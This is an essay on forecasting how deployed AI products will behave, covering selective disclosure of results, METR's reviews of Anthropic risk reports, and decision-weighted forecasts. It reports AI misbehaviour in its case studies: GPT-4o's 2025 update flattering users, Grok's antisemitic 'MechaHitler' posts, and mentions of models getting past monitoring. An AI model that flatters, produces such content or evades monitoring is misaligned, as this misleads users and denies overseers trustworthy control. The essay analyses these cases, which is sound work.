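Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images.

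To measure what a company could gain, the team entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% ranges, two identical copies would typically score about 12 points apart, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both looked good in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

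The experiment shows that choosing among scores can move a model several places on the leaderboard. It can't show how far Meta's choice moved Llama 4, because Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private versions. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and the test with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Cohere's models.

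The Arena also didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers got through the API. A forecaster relying on a top score could therefore be wrong about how good the winning version was and about which version people would use.

### Why silence should be bad news

Choosing the best score misleads people only if the other scores stay hidden. A forecaster can still learn something from a developer's silence. Suppose a developer runs a safety test, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the result was good. The developer publishes 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 tests, it would withhold about 70 good results and 210 bad ones. If the developer says nothing, the chance that the result was good is therefore 70/280, or 25%.

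Silence lowers the forecast much less if the company may never have run the test. If there is a 50% chance that it did, silence lowers the probability that the model would do well from 70% to about 60%. The forecaster should therefore look for signs that a result exists. A company that published its result on the same test for each of its last four models, but leaves it out of the fifth announcement, almost certainly has the result.

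In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that silence should be even worse news than this. Suppose companies have products of quality 1 to 5, all equally common, and can cheaply prove their quality to customers. If every company stays silent, customers assume the average, which is 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 do better by publishing, so they do. The remaining products are 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so companies with a 3 publish too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and companies with a 2 also publish. In the end only companies with a 1 stay silent, and customers correctly assume a 1 when they see no result. Economists call this unravelling.

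The argument holds only if customers can verify the results, publishing has few downsides, and customers know that the company has a result and draw the right conclusion from its silence. The first two conditions often don't hold for AI developers. Outsiders can't easily check a misbehaviour rate that comes from private conversations, and publishing a dangerous-capability test in detail may help attackers or rivals.

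Companies can have strategic reasons for silence too. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, describe several from earlier research. A company may withhold a good result because publishing it would make a later silence harder to explain. It may also avoid testing altogether, so that nobody can demand the results. Someone who wants to know how a model behaves should therefore worry that a test was never run, as well as that its result was withheld.

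### How people read silence

Jin and colleagues tested the unravelling argument with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one.

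Senders behaved partly as the theory predicts. They reported a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%. Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.3 on average, while the reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.7 across all sessions. In another version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

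Receivers underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers. Many of the same people hid low numbers when it was their turn to send. Telling receivers the true number after every round made them more accurate, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't make receivers more accurate, and neither did showing them statistics on what all the senders had done.

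Receivers without feedback would also have been wrong to assume the worst, since the hidden number was often a 2 and sometimes higher. The best guess lay between what people believed and what the theory predicts. A forecaster can make a similar guess about a company's silence by estimating how often it publishes good results and how often it publishes bad ones, as in the calculation that gave 25%.

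Forecasters of AI behaviour resemble the receivers who got no feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer withheld. Their problem is also harder, because the senders in the experiment always knew their number and couldn't lie about it. Forecasters can get some feedback by listing missing results, writing down a guess for each, and checking the guesses when a leak, a lawsuit or a later report reveals the answer. The results they can check will be a biased sample, since bad results may be more likely to leak, but checking these is better than never checking.

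### What METR's reviewers saw

Outside reviewers sometimes get to compare what a company published with what it left out. Anthropic removes some material from its risk reports before publishing them, but staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of the August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

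After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider who treated the gaps as neutral would have overrated the monitoring, just as the receivers overrated the hidden numbers, but would still have agreed with the reviewers about the overall level of risk. Missing examples of monitoring are mainly evidence about monitoring, so a forecaster should adjust the overall risk estimate only as far as it depends on how good the monitoring is.

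Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how a model got past the monitoring might teach someone else to do it. But the forecaster can correct for the gap without knowing the motive. Suppose monitoring failed in 30 cases out of 100, and a company publishes 20% of the failures and 80% of the successes. Readers will see 6 failures among 62 cases, a failure rate of about 10% instead of 30%, whatever the company's motive.

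Anthropic also publishes bad news about itself. The Next Web notes that the August report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the gap in the bioweapon filters. Such a record makes silence weaker evidence of a bad result. Suppose a company publishes 90% of its good results, and you put the probability of a good result at 70%. Silence lowers that probability to 25% if the company publishes 30% of its bad results, but only to 37% if it publishes 60% of them.

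Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. The publication of a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't use its veto to suppress criticism, though outsiders might never hear of a vetoed review. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

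Redactions had a much larger effect on a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

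METR could still publish its conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

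An outsider should update mainly on the independent reviewers' conclusions and only slightly on the redactions. Anthropic would want to hide trade secrets whether or not they made it look safe, and the reviewers had already taken the hidden evidence into account. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check.

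### One decision, two readings

Forecasters can agree on why a developer made a decision but disagree about what will follow. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. At the time, Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from general release. One question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

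The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, and the median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back voluntarily, and that they usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

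Both readings of the Mythos decision can be right, because it affects both the chance that dangerous models have arrived and the chance that a government imposes restrictions if they have. Suppose that before the announcement a forecaster gave a 40% chance that dangerous models had arrived, a 60% chance of restrictions if they had, and a 20% chance if they hadn't. The overall chance of restrictions was then 36%. If the announcement raises the chance that dangerous models have arrived to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 56%. But if voluntary restraint also halves the chance of restrictions given dangerous models, from 60% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 29%. The two effects cancel if restraint lowers that 60% to about 38%.

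The forecasters therefore disagreed about how governments respond to a company that restrains itself, and more information about Mythos would not have settled that. Past cases might help, such as industries that adopted safety rules before any law required them. A forecaster who sees two opposite readings of the same decision should split the forecast in this way and look for the number that determines whether it rises or falls.

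On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The directive didn't settle the LEAP question, because the question required a restriction on the initial release and Anthropic had already released both models. A question about any government restriction on access to a leading model would have resolved as Yes that day.

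The directive still gave some support to each group's view. The US government had shown it was willing to cut off access to a leading model, as the early group expected, and Anthropic's months of restraint had not prevented it. But the government acted after the release, which fits the late group's view of how governments regulate. The next day, a forecaster had good reason to raise the probability that the United States would intervene again, but less reason to expect it to do so before a launch.

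## Combining the estimates and revising them as news arrives

Once the forecaster has a probability for each of the developer's options and an estimate of behaviour under each one, a short calculation turns them into a single forecast:

P(behaviour) = sum over all options of P(option) × P(behaviour given that option)

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new chatbot model in March. The question is whether outside testers will find in April that the product endorses users' false medical beliefs in more than 5% of test conversations. The developer could ship the model as it is, ship it with a fix, or postpone it.

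| Option | Probability of the option | Probability of the behaviour under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship as is | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Ship with a fix | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Postpone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.38 |

If the developer postpones the release, the behaviour still has a 10% chance, because people would keep using the old model and it might fail the test too. The 0.6 is the probability of the behaviour if the developer sees its own test results and then chooses to ship the model unchanged, so it should already include anything we can infer about the results from that choice.

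The arithmetic is sound, but using it may not improve people's forecasts. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) compared people's direct forecasts of an adversary's action with forecasts recombined from their answers to smaller questions. It used three forecasting questions, on politics, products and sports. Recombining seemed to help the weaker forecasters and hurt the best ones. Writing down a direct forecast before doing the calculation therefore provides a useful check. If the two are far apart, at least one of the inputs probably needs another look.

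### When bad news lowers the forecast

Now a bad internal test of the new model leaks. The forecaster raises the probability of the behaviour from 0.6 to 0.8 if the developer ships the model as is, and from 0.2 to 0.3 if it ships with a fix, since a worse fault is harder to fix. The 0.1 for postponing stays the same because the test was not about the old model. If the developer's plans are also the same as before, the forecast rises:

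0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.51

But the developer may react. Suppose the forecaster now gives 0.2 to shipping as is, 0.5 to shipping with a fix and 0.3 to postponing:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.34

The news about the model was bad, yet the forecast for the product fell from 0.38 to 0.34.

A thermostat has a similar effect. On a colder day the heating runs for longer, so the indoor temperature barely changes, and a forecast based on the weather alone would wrongly predict a cold room. Unlike a thermostat, a developer may overcorrect, because its options are coarse. It may ship a slightly faulty model unchanged but withhold a badly faulty one, so users can be better off when the fault is worse. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update even though some of its testers felt that it was slightly off. If they had found it alarming, OpenAI might never have released it.

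Bad news should lower the forecast only if the developer is quite likely to react to it. Let r be the probability that the developer reacts as above, and suppose that otherwise its plans don't change. The forecast is then 0.51 − 0.17r, which is below the original 0.38 only if r is more than about 76%. If r is 50%, the forecast should rise to about 0.43.

There are several reasons why r might be low. The most obvious one here is that the developer already knows the results of its internal tests. If it ran the test in January and announced the March launch in February, it had already taken the result into account, and the leak can change its plans only through publicity. Sometimes the developer isn't measuring the behaviour at all. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its checks before launching the GPT-4o update, so no bad result on flattery could have stopped the launch. Or the developer may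 like the behaviour, because it keeps users happy or matches the owner's opinions.

The developer can also react too late to affect the answer. If the question is whether a behaviour will occur at any time in April, and it occurs on the first day, a fix on the third won't change the answer. The same fix could still decide a question about the behaviour's rate on 30 April.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of replies. Someone who saw the flags rise and forecast the next month's replies from them would have been too pessimistic.

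A good record is harder to interpret when developers step in to prevent incidents. A product may have had few incidents because its models were sound, or because the developer caught the faulty ones in time. If the developer then cuts its monitoring team, the record no longer justifies forecasting so few incidents, even though the model is the same.

For each piece of news, it helps to work in a fixed order:

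1. Revise the probability of the behaviour under each option, as if the developer had never heard the news.
2. Work out when the developer learned of it, and whether it can act before the question closes.
3. Revise the probabilities of the options.
4. Recalculate the total, and keep the old table with its date.

### How quickly measurements go out of date

Old measurements lose value because the developer may have replaced the configuration they describe. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month of a material change, meaning one that noticeably affects the behaviour in question. The probability that the old configuration survives six months is

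0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The forecaster can allow for this by mixing the old rate with the rate expected after a change. Say a behaviour occurred in 12 of every 100,000 replies at the last measurement, there is a 25% chance that the developer has made a material change since then, and the expected rate after a change is 40. The estimate is

0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 40 = 19 per 100,000

Real rates can move this much. In Williams and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT, hateful replies rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1. If the chance of a change is 10% each month, the chance that one has happened reaches 25% in just under three months. After six months the estimate would be about 25.

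The probability that the rate is above 30 is close to 25%, which nobody could work out from the figure of 19 alone.

The expected rate after a change can be higher than the old rate even if developers improve the behaviour as often as they worsen it. If a change is equally likely to triple a rate of 12 or to cut it to a third, the average afterwards is (36 + 4)/2, or 20. Expecting a rate as high as 40 would require a further reason, such as a looser policy or a new training method.

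The 10% is only an assumption, but we can compare it with measurements. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 API endpoints, each of which gives access to one provider's copy of a model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities the model had given to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over adjacent windows of 24 readings and flagged only large, unusual shifts.

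The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a constant rate, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing in a given month and a 65% chance of going six months without a change. The rate varied a lot by provider. Fireworks, which hosts other companies' models, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years.

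These figures cannot simply replace the 10%. A flagged change may not affect the behaviour the forecaster cares about, and the strict threshold will have missed some small changes that do. The team also could not confirm most of its findings. Two providers never replied to its questions, and two others declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The figures are also about APIs, and a consumer product can change much faster. OpenAI's release notes list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between 12 August 2024 and 25 April 2025, counting small ones, or one every 51 days on average. At that pace, the chance of at least one update in a 30-day month is

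1 − e^(−30/51) ≈ 44%

and the chance of six months without one is about 3%. The 10% figure fits this pace if a little under one update in five materially affects the behaviour in question. An update that changes how ChatGPT calls its image tool, like the one on 12 May 2025, would leave a measurement of flattery as good as before.

A constant monthly chance is a fallback for when the forecaster knows nothing about the schedule. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. From then on, the chance that GPT-4o measurements would still describe ChatGPT in March was practically zero, whatever the average pace of updates.

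Some changes are accidental. When OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings on 10 January 2026, it accidentally shortened a third, called Extended, and restored it only on 4 February. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A forecaster's list of possible changes therefore needs an entry for accidents as well as the developer's deliberate options.

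Outsiders can check for changes themselves. Most endpoints don't reveal token probabilities, so the 2026 paper uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts either one may appear. Even a tiny change to the model can shift how often each appears. A forecaster who finds a few such prompts and repeats them every week can learn cheaply that something has changed, and then spend money on measuring how the change affected the model's behaviour.

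### When to move in small steps and when to jump

Most news justifies only a small revision. Another thousand test conversations or a week without an announcement will change one or two of the inputs slightly. A large revision is justified when the developer acts, because the forecaster can then replace a set of probabilities with a fact.

In the example, the forecast after the leak is 0.34. It will change to 0.8 if the developer ships the model as is, 0.1 if it postpones, and 0.3 if it ships with a fix. The average of these three forecasts, weighted by the probability of each decision, is 0.34, as the expected-value rule requires. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the forecaster's uncertainty is 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.22. The developer's decision will reduce it by 0.06 on average, leaving about three quarters of it until the testers report.

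After a known change, pooling old and new data is a mistake. If the old configuration produced 12 bad replies in 100,000 and the new one has produced 4 in 10,000, pooling them gives 16 in 110,000, or 14.5 per 100,000, which mostly reflects a configuration that nobody uses any more. It is better to start a new record and use the old one only as a guide to what is plausible.

Data can also justify a jump in the estimate when nobody has announced a change. Suppose the forecaster who gives a 25% chance that the rate has changed from 12 to 40 per 100,000 now tests 10,000 replies. The expected number of bad replies is 1.2 at the old rate and 4 at the new one. Finding 4 is about 7.5 times as probable under the new rate, so the odds of a change would go from 1:3 to 2.5:1, and the estimate would rise from 19 to 32 per 100,000. If the test found only 1, the probability of a change would fall to 6%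 and the estimate to about 14. A difference of three replies matters this much because the forecaster already had a good reason to suspect a change. If the prior probability had been 1%, finding 4 bad replies would have raised it to only 7%.

An announced plan, such as Altman's promise of adult mode, can justify a large revision to a forecast, but the forecaster should make the full revision only when the change has taken effect.

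### Which estimate was wrong?

Suppose that, after the leak, the developer ships the model as is and the testers find the behaviour. The forecaster had given 0.2 to the decision and 0.8 to the behaviour under it. With the logarithmic score, the penalties are

- for the decision, −ln 0.2 = 1.61
- for the behaviour, −ln 0.8 = 0.22

The two penalties add up to 1.83, which is also the penalty for the 0.16 probability the forecaster gave to both things happening. The forecaster understood the model well but misjudged the developer's decision, so they should look again at how this developer reacts to bad tests instead of running more tests. The Brier score doesn't split in this way, which is one reason to use the logarithmic score here.

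The single forecast of 0.34 would have scored 1.08, and that score would not have shown where the error was. It would also have looked worse than the forecast of someone who ignored the developer's possible reaction, stayed at 0.51 and scored 0.67, either because they were right about this developer or because they were lucky.

One case can't show whether the forecast was bad or the forecaster was unlucky. Something with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a good forecast will sometimes get a penalty of 1.61. A fairer test compares each penalty with the average the forecaster should have expected, which is 1.03 for options at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and 0.50 for a behaviour at 0.8. If the penalties for decisions stay above their expected level over twenty or thirty questions, the forecaster is overconfident about decisions. Estimates of behaviour under the options the developer rejected can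 never be scored.

### ChatGPT's flattery, April and May 2025

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update include enough dates to try the method on a real case. The question is whether ChatGPT's default model would flatter users clearly more on 9 May 2025 than it had on 1 April. The probabilities below are illustrative and are for a forecaster who heard about each step as it happened.

| Date | What had happened | Forecast for 9 May |
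|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Nothing yet | 2% |
| 25 April | Update released | 10% |
| 27 April, daytime | Users complain of flattery | 48% |
| 27 April, late night | OpenAI edits the system prompt | 30% |
| 29 April | OpenAI has restored the old version | 3% |

The 2% comes from a base rate. Up to the end of March, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o every 57 days on average, which gives roughly a 23% chance of another update by 9 May. If one update in ten makes a model clearly more flattering, the chance of such an update by that date is about 2%. OpenAI did release an update on 25 April. Its note described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, which gave outsiders little reason to change the one-in-ten estimate.

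By Sunday 27 April the flattery was plain, and the forecast depended on how OpenAI would respond. OpenAI might leave the model alone (30% likely), only edit the prompt (40%) or restore the old version (30%). The chances of clear flattery on 9 May under these options were 90%, 50% and 3%, which gives a combined forecast of 48%. OpenAI's prompt edit ruled out the first option, and the forecast fell. OpenAI then restored the old version, so there was no clear flattery on 9 May, assuming that version behaved as it had before.

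The source of the forecaster's largest error changed during those days. On 23 April, the penalty was 1.47 for failing to expect an update and 2.30 for failing to expect that it would flatter people. On Sunday, it was 1.20 for doubting that OpenAI would restore the old version and only 0.03 for misjudging how that version would behave. Good tests of flattery would have helped before the launch, but by Sunday the forecaster mainly needed to know how OpenAI handles embarrassment.

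People inside OpenAI could have started well above 10%, because the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI later acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users, but users who enjoy flattery would also have liked a flattering model, so the result was weak evidence against flattery and may even have been evidence for it. The good results on other tests had a likelihood ratio close to 1 because none of those tests measured flattery. OpenAI had tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination, which a forecaster who only added up their separate effects would have missed.

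The restored version might soon change. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it was testing new fixes and refining its training methods and system prompts. In the weeks after an incident, the chance of another change is higher than the base rate.

### Grok's instructions, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag it in posts on X. For weeks before July 2025, Musk had promised to overhaul it, accusing it of repeating the views of the established media. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and that on 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

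xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, was an accident. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code had added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. They told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people. The old instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies.

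On 3 July, a forecaster could have asked whether Grok would post a string of openly antisemitic replies that month. Grok had already misbehaved twice in 2025 after instruction changes that xAI disowned. In February someone had told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and in May it had brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball. Two such changes in six months give about a 28% chance of another in any one month. An illustrative table might have been:

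| Option | Probability of the option | Probability of the behaviour under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI leaves the instructions alone | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| xAI loosens them on purpose | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| An accidental or unauthorised change | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.17 |

The new line in the public instructions ruled out the first row. That alone would have moved the forecast only to about 19%, because a deliberate change was already likely. But the line was blunt, and one sentence in a prompt can greatly change a chatbot's answers. A forecaster who raised the 0.15 in the second row to 0.30 for that reason would have reached 30%. An outsider probably could not have justified a much higher forecast before the posts appeared, because nobody outside xAI could have seen the code update on the night of 7 July.

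The score is hard to split between the decision and the behaviour because the cause is in dispute. If the accident was to blame, the forecast of 3 July loses 1.39 for the decision and 1.20 for the behaviour. If the deliberate line was enough on its own, the forecast loses 0.51 for the decision and 1.90 for the behaviour. xAI had an obvious interest in calling the episode an accident, but it had also run experiments to identify the lines responsible, named them, and said it would publish the new system prompt. Both causes may have contributed.

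The cause also affects what to expect next. Removing the old code would prevent a repeat if the code was the whole problem, but not if xAI was still deliberately making Grok more provocative. New York Times tests, reported by The Decoder, suggest that the deliberate changes continued. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers further to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

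After the incident, a forecaster should therefore have moved two forecasts in opposite directions. Praise for Hitler embarrassed xAI, which acted to stop it, so the forecast for more of it should have fallen within days. Musk had asked for a shift to the right, so evidence of one was a reason to expect more. The forecaster has to know what behaviour the developer wants before applying the thermostat argument.

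Measurements of Grok went out of date within days in July. Between 4 and 15 July, xAI edited Grok's public instructions, accidentally added the old ones, removed them and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's announcement of another prompt edit. Before that edit, Grok 4 had searched the web when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and it had looked up what Musk thought when asked for its own opinion. Even a week-old measurement of a product that changes this quickly deserves little weight.

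### How long a fault lasts

A forecaster who learns of a new fault needs to estimate how likely it is to still be there when the question closes. Past reversals offer a rough base rate. The table includes the three changes to Claude Code from spring 2026.

| Change | Time until the developer reversed or stopped it |
|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 days to the start of the rollback |
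| Claude Code's cap on the length of replies | 4 days |
| o4-mini's rise in content flags | Under a week |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2's shortened Extended thinking | 25 days |
| Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort | 34 days |

Offensive or embarrassing behaviour tended to end within days, while changes that made a product somewhat worse often lasted for weeks. If a chatbot starts insulting its users today, a forecast for next month should be close to the rate before the fault. If it starts giving slightly lazier answers, the best guess is a mixture of the old and new rates. The sample has only seven cases, all faults that the developer eventually acknowledged and corrected. Including faults that nobody noticed, or that the developer decided to keep, would make the typical duration longer.

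## What studies show about how far forecasters move

Most studies of how people revise forecasts are about world politics, sales figures or coloured balls in an urn. They can still suggest which mistakes to expect when people forecast a frozen model's test score, and which to expect when they forecast something a developer can change quickly.

### Small steps in a geopolitical tournament

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues' *Small steps to accuracy* (2020) analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether an event in world politics, such as a president losing office, would happen by a certain date. Many of these outcomes depended on people's choices, but usually those of many people over weeks or months.

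The main analysis covers 515 people who forecast alone. On average they made two forecasts per question, and a typical revision was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, made about five forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time.

The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.15, while people who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.22. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25 on this scale.

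Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, since the people who made them were more accurate from the start and had less to correct. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at first but were much more accurate by the end.

Atanasov and colleagues found that the average forecaster had, if anything, moved slightly too little, so their study doesn't imply that people should hold back. They recalculated the forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made people's last forecasts up to 4% worse, while revisions 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% better.

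The tournament also randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and updating. Training made forecasts 8% to 10% more accurate in each season, and trained people's revisions were 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions, with a range of 9% to 55%. That share is less certain than the effect of training, because the size of revisions was not randomly assigned. Training may have improved people's first forecasts, which would have raised accuracy and left less to revise.

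### Does this hold when one decision can flip the answer?

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to settings where large shifts are common. They give the example of drug trials, where the public learns a lot in a few steps. News about an AI product often arrives the same way, through a launch, delay or rollback. But the tournament included sudden events such as the Arab Spring, and the researchers think their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change.

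Their own breakdown of the questions only weakly supports that view. In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the event had not happened by the deadline. On those questions, small revisions were clearly associated with accuracy. On the rest, the association was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. But only 165 people had answered enough of these other questions, so the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect.

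Deadlines may also explain part of the advantage of small steps. When a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, and weeks pass without it happening, the right forecast usually falls a little at a time. But suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a chatbot will refuse some request next month, and the developer then releases a version that lowers the right forecast to 5%. A forecaster who moved 11 points at a time would need eight revisions to get there. Superforecasters would probably not do that, since an average of 11 points can include a few very large moves.

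The habit of checking often should still help with both kinds of forecast.

### Red urns and blue urns

Laboratory experiments can show whether people move their forecasts too far, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Massey and Wu (2005) studied sudden changes in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Participants watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time, starting with an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened.

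The 40 participants knew the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%, and the mix of balls, which ranged from 60:40 to 90:10. With 90:10 urns, a blue ball is a clear signal because it is nine times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, but with 60:40 urns it is only one and a half times as likely.

People took these facts into account, but not nearly enough. In the setting with the most frequent switches and the clearest signals, a blue ball should have raised people's estimates of the probability of a switch by about 23 points, but it raised them by about 12. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, the figures were 6 and 2.

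Massey and Wu predicted that the shortfall in points would be larger in the unstable setting, and it was. But as a share of the correct movement, the shortfall was larger in the stable setting, so these averages alone only weakly support the prediction. A model fitted to all the answers supports it better. People behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4%, and a 20% chance were about 10%.

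The second experiment removed another possible explanation, that random errors near the ends of the probability scale had produced the pattern. Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls that led to almost the same correct answer in different settings:

- With a 5% chance of a switch and 60:40 urns, three reds followed by three blues give a probability of 41%.
- With a 15% chance of a switch and 80:20 urns, the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also gives 41%.

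People tended to answer too high in settings like the first and too low in settings like the second. Of the 32 participants, 29 showed this pattern in most comparisons.

In the third experiment, 50 people earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy setting, they first did so when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average, but in the most unstable and clear setting, they waited until it was 90%.

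Massey and Wu call the cause "system neglect". People react mainly to the signal they see and too little to features of the system that produced it, such as how often it changes. Three blue balls in a row look equally striking in any setting, so people give them similar weight everywhere. As a result, they overreact where changes are rare and signals are unreliable, and underreact where changes are common and signals are reliable.

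The theory predicts only the difference between settings. In the first experiment people underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, while in the third they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. A forecaster can use the theory to guess which estimates need a second look, but not to work out how much to correct them.

### Do the results replicate?

Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the first experiment with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. The last two rows of this table apply the odds rule to their figures:

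| | Stable setting, noisy signal | Unstable setting, clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of a switch per draw | 1% | 10% |
| Chance people acted on | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Actual likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5 | 9 |
| Ratio people acted on | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Correct probability of a switch after one blue ball | 1.5% | 50% |
| Probability implied by people's figures | 7% | 20% |

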